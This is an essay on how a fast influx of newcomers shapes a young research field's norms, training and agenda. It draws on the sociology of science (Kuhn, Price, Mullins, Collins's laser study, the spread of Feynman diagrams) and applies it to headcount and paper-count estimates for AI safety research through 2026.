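# How a rapid influx of researchers changes the norms and agenda of a young research field

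## What a research specialty is and how one forms

A research specialty is a group of researchers who work on related problems, read one another and judge one another's work. Specialties usually start small, but some grow so fast that newcomers, people in their first years in the field, outnumber the incumbents already there. Sociologists, historians and economists have studied how such an influx affects the way newcomers learn the work, whose habits prevail, which problems attract people and what counts as good evidence. AI safety, the research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, is a recent case. In the early 2000s only a handful of people worked on it. It now has its own institutes, training programmes and funders, and teams inside the large AI companies.

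Sleep research was a typical specialty around 1970. It depended on communication among a small group of key people and research centres, according to *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter on charting science by its citations. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a specialty should behave. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir in the National Academies Press' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), gives an example from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1949, where Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, insisted at every seminar that the results fit some "pretty hypothesis". A field's agenda is how its people and effort are distributed over problems. The historian of science Derek Price raised a question about the agenda of physics in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) when he asked whether the dominance of nuclear physics was slowing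 growth elsewhere in physics.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully written down, so people pick it up by working alongside those who have it. A biologist may see at a glance that a cell culture has gone bad but be unable to explain how they can tell. A canon is the small set of works that everyone in the field should know and cite. *Mapping the Structure of Science* describes a count, from early 1972, of how often new papers cited the same two older works. For plate tectonics, the count identified ten works, and 35 of the 45 possible pairs among them passed the threshold of three joint citations. An orthodoxy is a set of views or methods that researchers can't depart from without harming their careers. A popular theory becomes an orthodoxy when hiring committees start to turn down people who doubt it.

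### Paradigms, and fields without one

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, used the word "paradigm" for what a scientific community agrees on. *Scientific revolutions, specialization and the discovery of the structure of DNA* (Politi, 2017) explains that a paradigm includes a set of admired past achievements, or exemplars, from which scientists learn which problems are worth solving, how to attack them and what an acceptable answer looks like. This agreement lets them do what Kuhn called normal science, long stretches of cumulative puzzle-solving. If too many puzzles remain unsolved, the community may enter a crisis, and a revolution may replace the old paradigm with a new one. Critics complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in too many senses, and he later relied on the narrower idea of the exemplar.

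Before a field has its first paradigm, it consists only of schools. Kuhn's example was electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters took attraction to be the basic electrical effect and repulsion a side issue, others gave the two equal standing, and a third group cared mostly about conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Each school had its favourite experiments, and each author had to begin from the foundations. A newcomer to such a field has to choose a school first, usually with little to go on except who happens to be teaching, whereas a newcomer to a field with a paradigm can read the textbook and take up a puzzle.

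Politi notes that Kuhn's account is circular because it defines a community as the group that shares a paradigm, and a paradigm as what a community shares. To avoid this, one has to identify communities some other way, and counting is the obvious method.

### Growth curves and invisible colleges

Price was the great counter. In his 1951 paper he tallied publications on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, and found that their total had doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880. For science as a whole, Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, put the doubling time at 10 to 15 years over nearly three centuries. Growth like that has to stop somewhere, and Price's favourite description of how it stops was the logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

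N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the size of the field at time t, in people or papers. K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate when the field is far below the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the field reaches half of K, and e is the constant 2.718. Long before t₀, growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/r. The field adds the most people or papers per year around t₀, and fewer each year after that. Price pointed out that the bend in the curve lasts about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. This agrees with the formula, in which growth from a quarter of K to three quarters takes 2 ln 3 / r, or 3.2 doubling times. That is about 38 years, most of a working life, for a science that doubles every twelve years, and about six years, little more than a doctorate, for a specialty that doubles every two.

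The doubling time also determines what share of a field's members are new. If nobody leaves, half of the members at any moment arrived within the last doubling time. About one member in nine has been there for less than two years if the doubling time is Price's 11.8 years, and one in two if it is two years. But people do leave, and Price thought that growth of about 7% a year was the difference between an entry rate of perhaps 17% and an exit rate of 10%, because most authors who have published only one or two papers never publish again. Net growth therefore understates how many newcomers need teaching.

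Price also noticed from the citations that papers form clusters. A typical cluster was the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. He called such a group an "invisible college", reviving a phrase of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. The group reduces an unmanageable number of researchers to one that its members can deal with in person.

In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane examined whether members of a specialty actually knew one another or just read the same journals, using rural sociology and mathematics as cases. Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* that the early studies did find social networks. The 1972 book also proposed that specialties grow along an S-curve because ideas spread through personal contact, a model she later described as highly speculative. The data were limited, and the studies looked at each field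 at a single point in time.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom was more critical. His review of Crane's book, quoted in Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), objected that straight lines or exponentials fitted most of her graphs just as well. Chubin also relays a more basic worry that a specialty has no natural boundary, so the shape of its curve depends partly on which papers the analyst includes. Price's own algebra data raise doubts too, because after 1880 that literature kept growing by a roughly constant amount each year instead of leveling off.

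Teli and Dutta (2020), in *Revisiting De Solla Price*, reviewed 198 articles on the growth of various literatures, which reported 214 growth models. Of these, 35% were exponential, 31% followed no definite pattern and only 15% were logistic. Teli and Dutta count both the exponential and logistic cases as support for Price, since an exponential may be the lower half of an S-shaped curve. That seems too generous, because a curve that has not bent yet is no evidence about whether growth will level off, become linear or collapse.

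Growth in a field can also end in a crash. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, plotted the number of physics doctorates that American universities granted each year. The number rose steeply after 1945 and fell about as steeply from the early 1970s. Kaiser compares this shape to a speculative bubble, in which hope and hype feed on each other until prices collapse. The contrast with Price arises partly because Kaiser plotted yearly numbers, while Price's 1951 curves were running totals. When a running total follows an S-shaped curve, the yearly additions to it also rise and then fall. But a field that settles at a steady size needs a steady intake to replace those who leave, and no steady state followed the physics boom. Kaiser does not claim that every science behaves this way.

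The physics was sound, but budgets for education and defence had shrunk. Other literatures die because the finding behind them was false. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) gives the examples of cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water. In both cases, papers multiplied after an exciting report and stopped when other scientists could not confirm it. During a boom, a field that will later die for either reason can look to its members much like one that will last.

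### The phage group in four stages

Nicholas Mullins, who like Crane was one of a small set of researchers Price had encouraged, wanted to know how such a circle forms. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972), he examined the phage group, biologists who studied bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and helped to found molecular biology. He divided the growth of a specialty into four stages, which *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) describes in detail.

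Mullins's "normal" stage needs only two established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way, and they may never have met. It involves no joint work and no students, and it has little to do with Kuhn's normal science. For phage the two were Delbrück and Salvador Luria, neither of whom had trained the other. In 1935 Delbrück, then a young physicist in Germany, contributed a quantum-mechanical model of the gene to a paper on mutation. Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies* recounts that Luria, an Italian doctor bored with medicine, read the paper a few years later in Rome.

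In the network stage, researchers talk regularly in pairs and threes, but the groupings keep changing. Luria and Delbrück met in the United States in 1940, and Delbrück invited Luria to spend the next summer on phage experiments at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. In 1943 Delbrück sought out Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. These three formed the nucleus of the group. They worked in different cities, kept in touch through visits, letters and seminars, and gathered a few others around them in the summers. Organised training began in 1945, after the group had agreed to work on a common set of phages, when Delbrück set up a phage course at Cold Spring Harbor. The course ran for 26 summers, and according to the National Academies Press memoir, he was the principal instructor for the first three. According to Blue Skies Bench Space, a history-of-science site, the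 course aimed to produce converts, who took home the group's methods and its idea of fun.

A cluster forms when scientists who have been in loose contact gather in one or a few places. Mullins's minimum is three or more people with doctorates who reinforce one another's interests, plus some graduate students. He noted that few scientists in a field ever have graduate students, and that those few usually do most of its research. By this stage the members see themselves as a group, and outsiders have a name for it. Delbrück accepted a chair at Caltech at the end of 1946, and recruits followed quickly. Luria took on James Watson as a doctoral student in 1947, and by the summer of 1948 Watson was at Cold Spring Harbor with the Delbrücks, the Lurias and two other young phage workers, Gunther Stent and Seymour Benzer. The following year the Caltech seminars met several times a week. The group was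 still tiny, and Delbrück's "Class of 49" consisted of two visitors. Up to 1953 about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology, and newcomers could already be senior in another field. Jean Weigle, one of the two visitors in 1949, was head of a physics institute in Geneva.

In the last stage, the specialty proper, researchers are recruited and trained through institutions rather than friendships. The cluster's students succeed, find posts elsewhere and train students of their own. Members of the American phage group, for example, worked for a time at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, which had earlier sent Elie Wollman to Caltech. By the 1960s there were at least hundreds of molecular biologists, and almost every American line of teachers and students among them led back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. Researchers at this stage know some of each other's work but no longer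 know everyone, and Harvey describes a lack of community spirit as the penalty for success.

The sequence is more persuasive as history than as a general law. In Harvey's judgment, Mullins supported its wider use with a few unsystematic examples. Mullins also took the supply of money and posts as given. By his own account, most groups never get through the stages because they lack a research programme, a leader, or a place to train students. A study that starts with the founders of molecular biology picks a group already known to have succeeded, so it is bound to find a path to that field.

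### When scattered groups join up

*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) made a larger comparison, using co-authorship in eight fields, including superstring theory, carbon nanotubes, quantum computing, prions and H5N1 influenza. It mapped each field as a network in which two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. Every network began as small, separate groups. In seven fields, these groups later joined into one large component, in which chains of co-authors connected most of the field's authors. The groups in the eighth field, cold fusion, never joined, although it had hundreds of papers and many authors.

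The number of links L in these networks grows with the number of authors N roughly as L = c·N^α, where c and α are constants for each field. If α is above 1, links per author increase as the field grows. Most fields had an α between 1.05 and 1.38. At the top of that range, a tenfold increase in authors multiplies links per author by about 2.4. For cold fusion, α was about 1, so the average number of collaborators per author stayed about the same as the field grew.

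In *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, a follow-up on seven fields, Bettencourt and Kaiser estimated how large each network was when it joined up. For five of them, the figure was between 60 authors (prions and the related disease scrapie) and 178 (cosmic strings, a topic in cosmology), within Price's range for an invisible college. String theory, for example, joined up at 79 authors and later grew to 25,000. Sustainability science and nanotechnology did not join up until they had more than 5,000 authors, perhaps because each is really several specialties under one label. When the networks joined up, they were chains of tight cliques, each linked to the next by a few people, so the unity of a young field may depend on very few people.

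A single failed field provides little basis for comparison. The databases also depend on keyword and citation searches, so Chubin's concern about where to draw a specialty's boundaries applies here too. Co-authorship data miss conversations that never lead to a joint paper, and in Mullins's account a specialty begins with such conversations.

### AI safety as a small network

Much of the early work in AI safety was that kind of conversation. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the United States. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For about a decade the people who worked full-time on the dangers of very capable AI were few enough to know one another, and they argued largely on blogs and mailing lists. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a conference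 in Puerto Rico in January 2015 drew in machine-learning researchers and money. Two programme statements also appeared in these years, and Mullins's scheme places such statements late in the network stage. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason (2014). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, proposed experiments on the kind of learning systems companies were already building. Like Kuhn's electricians, the two groups had related fears but quite different ideas of what a solution would look like.

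## How fast AI safety has grown and who the newcomers are

Someone who was in the field in 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference, recalls that at most about 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, the danger that it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The recollection appears in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), probably the fullest public headcount so far. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 people for 2025, compared with its author's earlier estimate of 400 for 2022.

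### Counting people

These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on AI safety count as one. For 2025 the author listed organizations, checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn entries and publications, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess. This gave 604 people at 67 active technical organizations and 500 at 49 organizations that work on policy, governance or advocacy. The UK government's AI Security Institute had the largest technical team, with 50 people. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

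Readers soon found gaps in the list. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, counted about 18 technical people there, where the list had 10, and pointed out that the list leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on AI safety but don't use the name. The list also overcounts in places. It has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count.

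Another commenter noticed that the figures for past years were higher in the 2025 version than in the 2022 version, and inferred that the current technical total might be too low by 50–100%. Part of the increase arises because the 2025 version applies each organization's current staff count to every year since it opened, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The current total is probably too low, but the upward revision is weak evidence of by how much.

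The same assumption provides a check on the growth figure. On the 2025 list, organizations that already existed in 2022 account for 386 technical posts and 294 non-technical ones, or 680 in total, compared with an estimate of 400 made in 2022. The 680 is surely too high for 2022, because many of these organizations have hired since. But the original estimate for non-technical work was only 100, and a gap that wide suggests that the later list also uses broader criteria. The Leverhulme Centre, for example, went from about 4 people to 25. So the field grew by somewhere between 60% and 175% in three years, and the lower end deserves more attention than it usually gets.

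No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The column is mainly about staffing at the big AI companies, and the 2025 list has only 90 technical people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, so the guess is compatible with the list. If the field had kept growing as it did from 400 to 1,100, it would have passed 1,500 in the autumn of 2026, but that is only an extrapolation.

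### What share of the field is new

With a growth rate and an exit rate, one can work out how much of a field consists of newcomers. Suppose a field has N members now, has been growing at a continuous rate g per year, and loses its members at a rate d per year. T years ago it had N·e^(−gT) members. Of these, a fraction e^(−dT) are still there. Members with at least T years in the field therefore make up e^(−gT) × e^(−dT) of the present total, and everyone else arrived more recently:

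share with under T years = 1 − e^(−(g+d)T)

AI safety grew from 400 members in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which is about 40% a year and a doubling time of just over two years. If nobody left, 64% of the members in 2025 had been in the field for less than three years. If 10% left each year, the share was 73%, and about 900 people had to join to produce the net gain of 700.

Starting from 680 people instead of 400 lowers the two shares to 38% and 54%. Even 38% is high for a profession. A science that doubles every 11.8 years, Price's figure for algebra, would have 16% of its members in their first three years if nobody left.

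MATS (2026), a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, reported that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. If all the alumni initially entered the field and had been out of the program for two and a half years on average, about 9% left the field each year. MATS is very selective, though, and people who came in by less prestigious routes may well leave faster.

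The formula also assumes that everybody is equally likely to leave, which is false in at least one neighbouring field. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu, 2015) followed 1.3 million people who published computer science papers between 1960 and 2009. About 53% of newcomers never published again after their first year. The rest dropped out at about 5% a year, more or less regardless of how long they had been in the field.

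If AI safety is similar, its established members leave slowly, so the 5% rate is the better one to use in the formula, which then gives a newcomer share of 69%. The many people who leave soon after arriving hardly affect that share, because they are gone before anyone counts, but someone still had to teach them. When half of all arrivals leave within a year, a field has to take in two people to keep one. The comparison is imperfect because these data count a biologist who once co-authored a computing paper as a departure, whereas someone who takes a full-time job at a safety organization has made a larger commitment.

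### Counting papers

Papers give a second measure of growth. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the three main machine-learning conferences, and they publish a large part of the field's peer-reviewed research. A 2026 project took all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 and used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each one from its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety.

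| Year | Papers on AI safety | All accepted papers | AI safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of accepted machine learning papers more than quadrupled in these years, while the number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share of the total rose 25-fold.

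The early figures are so small that a few errors could change them greatly. If the model wrongly included one of every 300 papers on other subjects, that would account for all nine of the safety papers in 2019, but only 37 of the 999 in 2026. The 25-fold rise is therefore a rough figure. The rise since 2023, from 1.5% to 8.3%, would still be large even with errors of that size.

Deciding where AI safety ends is harder. The compilers concede that its border with the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they have published their instructions to the model and its reasoning on each paper so that others can check. The biggest topic among the safety papers is interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Explainability, which can mean nearly the same thing, belongs to a different class, so a slightly different instruction could presumably move many papers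 from one class to the other.

The model applied the same instructions to every year, so the rise can't come from analysts becoming more generous over time. Some of it could come from researchers describing similar work differently. The model saw only titles and abstracts, and a researcher who once justified a paper with the example of spam filters may now mention dangerous AI in the first sentence and run much the same experiments.

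The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, where much AI safety research appears. The classifier found only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had about ten people working on that subject alone in 2025.

### Two different populations

The compilers also searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full text of the safety papers for links to a fixed list of organizations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check every match. The list covers dedicated safety organizations (institutes, programmes, company teams and funders set up specifically for AI safety) and bodies with much broader purposes, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Montreal AI institute Mila and the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2019, five of the nine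 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one, or 16%.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the later years show the same decline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link over the whole period, compared with roughly a third of those published before 2026. The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop. A list that lacked newer organizations would distort the trend more, because it would miss links mainly in recent years. But matching the 2019 share would take 530 linked papers instead of 150, and the compilers are unlikely to have overlooked that many.

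Papers linked to the listed organizations increased thirtyfold between 2019 and 2026, while papers with no such link increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

The headcount and the paper count describe different groups of people. The headcount covers employees of listed organizations, almost half of whom work on policy, governance or advocacy and seldom write machine-learning papers. People outside the headcount wrote most of the counted papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the headcount grew by a factor of 2.75 at most, while the paper count grew by a factor of 15.

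The newcomer share of 64% or 73% therefore applies to the staff of the dedicated organizations. The share must be higher among people who write safety papers. If their number grew as fast as the number of papers, about 94% of those active in 2025 had been writing about AI safety for less than three years, though many had been publishing on machine learning for a decade.

### Beginners, switchers and relabelled work

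Some of the growth in AI safety comes from beginners, some from experienced researchers who switch from another field, and some from relabeling existing work as AI safety, which adds no new people.

Beginners mostly come through fellowships and courses. According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete a research fellowship that year, about twice the entire 2025 headcount. The number of individuals is lower because some do two or three fellowships in a row. Even so, the organizations on the 2025 list couldn't employ them all without growing enormously.

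Some newcomers come from other fields, as the Geneva physicist Jean Weigle did when he joined Delbrück's phage group. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic advertised a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who wanted to move into AI safety (Anthropic, 2026). It required no background in machine learning. Residents stay for six weeks to six months, are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and each have a mentor from the company. Anthropic reasoned that as AI models improve, the scarce skill is judging which research is worth doing, and that senior people in other fields often have it already. That may be right about research in general, but it is less certain that such judgment carries over to a field with different problems.

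Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two groups in computer science. They called newcomers "immigrants" if they spent their first year publishing alone or only with other newcomers, and "offspring" if they had at least one established co-author. Immigrants made up 91% of newcomers in 1960, when there were hardly any computer scientists to write with, and about 22% in 2009. A young field may therefore draw its first researchers from other fields and later train its own. But the definition considers only co-authors, not experience. A professor who spends three months at Anthropic and publishes with a mentor would count as offspring, and two undergraduates who write a paper on their own would count as immigrants. The measure still shows how many newcomers started without an established co-author. Neither of the two counts for AI safety tracks individual authors, so nobody can yet calculate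 this share from them.

Relabelled work is the hardest to see. In the conference data for 2020 to 2022, the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Machine-learning researchers had been working on this for years, many because they cared about security or were curious about why the models failed. When an analyst or a funder starts to call such work AI safety, the field grows even though nobody has changed jobs. Whoever does the counting can have the same effect by including more people, as with the 21 extra people at the Leverhulme Centre.

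Each kind of newcomer makes different demands on established researchers. Beginners have to learn how to do research. Experienced switchers can already do research but don't know the field's literature or its old arguments. A robustness group whose work has been relabelled as AI safety may not want instruction, and may not accept the established researchers' judgment of its work. Most newcomers on the staff of dedicated organizations are probably beginners or switchers. The relabelled share of conference papers could be large, but no one has measured it.

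### Money, jobs and alarm

AI safety fellowships have many more applicants than places. The MATS programme received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round and made 126 offers (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, reports that each fellowship turns away hundreds of people and sometimes thousands.

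With seventeen applicants for every place, the growth of the dedicated organizations depends mainly on the number of places. Each place requires money and mentors' time. Philanthropists funded most of the early places, and governments and companies now fund some too. The UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, neither of which existed in 2022, account for 125 of the people in the 2025 headcount. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers who want to work on safety. Of the 604 technical posts on the list, 243 are at organizations that opened in 2023 or later.

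However, some fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for. If selectors can't find enough applicants they consider good, a larger or stronger pool would help. So interest matters to some extent, particularly among experienced people, whom employers in the field find hard to recruit.

A professor who already has a salary and a laboratory doesn't need a fellowship to write a paper on AI safety, so the conference count can rise directly with interest. It rose most steeply in 2024, with papers submitted between the autumn of 2023 and the following spring, the first full round of deadlines after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. Funding for safety research was also growing, and researchers now had capable language models to experiment on. Because these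 changes overlapped, it isn't possible to tell from the timing which contributed most to the rise.

### The surge of attention in September 2026

Public alarm is easier to observe in September 2026, because attention jumped within days. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported 159 million views for the post and 41 million for a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and agreed that AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

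It is unclear whether more people then applied to work in the field, because no programme appears to have published applicant numbers from before and after. The timing of application deadlines also makes the question harder to answer. Newton dates Coxon's post to 7 September, while Hiscott and Hendrycks date it to the 9th. MATS (2026) had closed applications for its winter fellowship on the 6th. The Cambridge fellowship ERA (2026) accepted applications until the 13th, which left anyone prompted by the news less than a week to apply. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), many of the winter programmes had closed by October, so most people who became interested that month would have had to wait for the next round.

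One later case gives little sign of a rapid influx. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organizations. The organizers advertised it everywhere they could about a week before it was due to start, and expected a boom in sign-ups. In the first two days they got five, three of which were spam. They filled 30 places and turned away some strong candidates, but only after several days of hard recruiting. However, interest in a new programme for would-be founders at a week's notice is a poor measure of demand for ordinary research posts. Application numbers for Anthropic's residency, which was open to applicants until 22 November, would be a better measure if the company published them.

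## How tacit knowledge is passed on when novices outnumber teachers

Funders can pay for more fellowship places within a year, but nobody can produce experienced mentors that quickly. The shortage of mentors would matter little if newcomers could learn to do research from papers and online courses, but sociologists have long argued about how much people can learn that way. The best-known evidence concerns a laser.

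### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser needed at most about £2,000 of equipment, and somebody who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building it reached Britain.

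The sociologist Harry Collins began in the summer of 1971 by asking each laboratory he found to name others, and identified seven this way. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but found no more laboratories. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the necessary knowledge by whether its laser worked.

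Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. The person they learned from also had to have built one. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

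A laser's circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not where to put it. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that someone working from the diagram would naturally stand this big, heavy part on the bench. The lead to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. A visitor to another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

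Sometimes the people with a working laser didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossibly hard. But another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

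Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. British universities that saw one another as rivals answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. This secrecy makes the study harder to interpret, because a more candid paper could supply details that were withheld, but not knowledge its authors didn't know they had. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the first thing an American group did with it was phone the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

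Collins conceded that he had picked a case that suited his argument, because the device was new and experimental and much of the skill was therefore visible in objects. How much such cases prove is still disputed. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) looked back on a two-decade quarrel over the quality of sapphire, in which Western laboratories could not reproduce measurements made in Moscow, and called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

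The study also shows how teaching burdens the teachers. Most British laboratories relied on a single well-equipped defence laboratory, which became less accessible as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors said that his development work had stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. He estimated that he travelled 86,000 miles that year.

### Feynman diagrams and the postdocs

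Theoretical physics should be easier to learn from written work than experimental physics, because there is no apparatus to build. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about electrons and light. Each line and junction in a diagram stands for a factor in an equation, so a physicist can draw the ways in which two electrons might exchange photons, turn each drawing into a mathematical term and add up the terms.

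When Feynman first presented his diagrams, hardly any of the leading theorists in the room could follow him. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had spent months talking with Feynman, then worked out step-by-step rules for using them. He published the rules in 1949, after which anyone with access to a physics library could read them.

Dyson had moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the autumn of 1948. A building there was not finished on time, so he and 11 other young theorists spent much of the term in one office, where he taught them the method. They soon left for teaching jobs elsewhere and trained students of their own. Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, found that between 1949 and 1954 these postdocs and people they had trained wrote more than four-fifths of the articles that used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.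 Of the 114 authors in all, more than 80% were still graduate students or postdocs when they started to use the method. Most older physicists never learned it.

For *The power of a good idea* (2005), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues went through the journals page by page to count the authors who used Feynman diagrams. Citations would have given a misleading count, because many authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and others soon used the diagrams without citing either.

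Departments that had no contact with the Princeton group made no use of the diagrams, even years after the rules were in print. At the University of Pennsylvania, a graduate student was interested in the problems that the diagrams solved, but Fritz Rohrlich, an early convert of Dyson's, had to advise the student to change topic or leave because nobody in town could teach the method. Other physicists in these departments may simply not have been interested in those problems. In the Soviet Union, the diagrams caught on only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s, but this is weaker evidence that contact was needed, since Bettencourt and colleagues also mention institutional resistance there.

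The same researchers point out that the diagrams later became familiar enough for people to learn them, at least in principle, from books and lecture notes. So the need for personal contact can fade as textbooks are written, but it is greatest while a field is young, when the fewest people can provide it.

Contact can still spread a skill quickly. Feynman diagrams spread from 12 people in an office to 114 published authors in six years. The number doubled about every two years, roughly the pace at which AI safety's headcount grew after 2022. The diagrams spread this fast because the postdocs started teaching almost at once and had only one technique to pass on. Even so, the technique changed as it spread. Students at Cornell drew the diagrams differently from students at Columbia or Rochester, and a group at Berkeley almost entirely dismissed Dyson's rules.

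### How many novices a field can train

If skill needs contact, then the number of teachers limits how fast a field can grow. Suppose it has T trained researchers and a share m of them supervise novices. Each supervisor has s novices at a time, and each novice stays for τ years. At any moment there is room for m·s·T novices, and each place becomes free every τ years, so

yearly intake ≤ (m·s / τ) × T

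If a fifth of a field's 100 trained researchers each supervise three novices for a year (m = 0.2, s = 3, τ = 1), the field can train 60 people a year. If everybody stays, it grows by 60% a year and doubles in about a year and a half. AI safety's growth of about 40% a year would fit within that limit if two-thirds of the novices stayed and nobody else left.

With three months of training (τ = 0.25), the same 20 supervisors can take 240 novices a year. Shortening the training is the easiest change to make because it requires neither more supervisors nor larger groups.

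What novices lose by leaving after three months depends on what they would have learned in the other nine. In Collins's study, laboratories that tried to build a laser after a visit often failed, then phoned or went back. A novice who leaves after three months may miss that second round of help. Three months is usually enough for one project, which the mentor may well have chosen, and the novice may be gone before anyone knows whether it was worth doing. Technique probably suffers less than the judgment of what to work on, because a bug in the code shows up the same day, while it can take a year to find out that a question was badly chosen.

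The loss can also compound. If people with three months of training count as trained and begin to teach at the same rate, the field grows by a factor of 1.6 every quarter, or 6.6 in a year. By then 85% of its "trained" researchers have less than a year's experience. Something like this worked for Dyson's postdocs, but they had finished or nearly finished their doctorates and were adding one method to what they knew.

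The formula holds m and s constant, but in practice both can change. More of the field's members can teach, though this leaves them less time for their own research. Novices also learn from one another, as they did in the Princeton office, so a supervisor may cope better with six novices who share a room than with six scattered across the world. But a supervisor's attention is still limited, and American physics after the war gives an idea of what happens when it runs out.

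### The postwar physics boom

From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics PhDs that American universities awarded each year doubled every 13 years. Between 1945 and 1951, according to Kaiser, it doubled every 1.7 years, nearly twice the pace of chemistry. By the mid-1950s, the universities were producing as many physicists every two years as they had in the whole period from 1861 to 1929.

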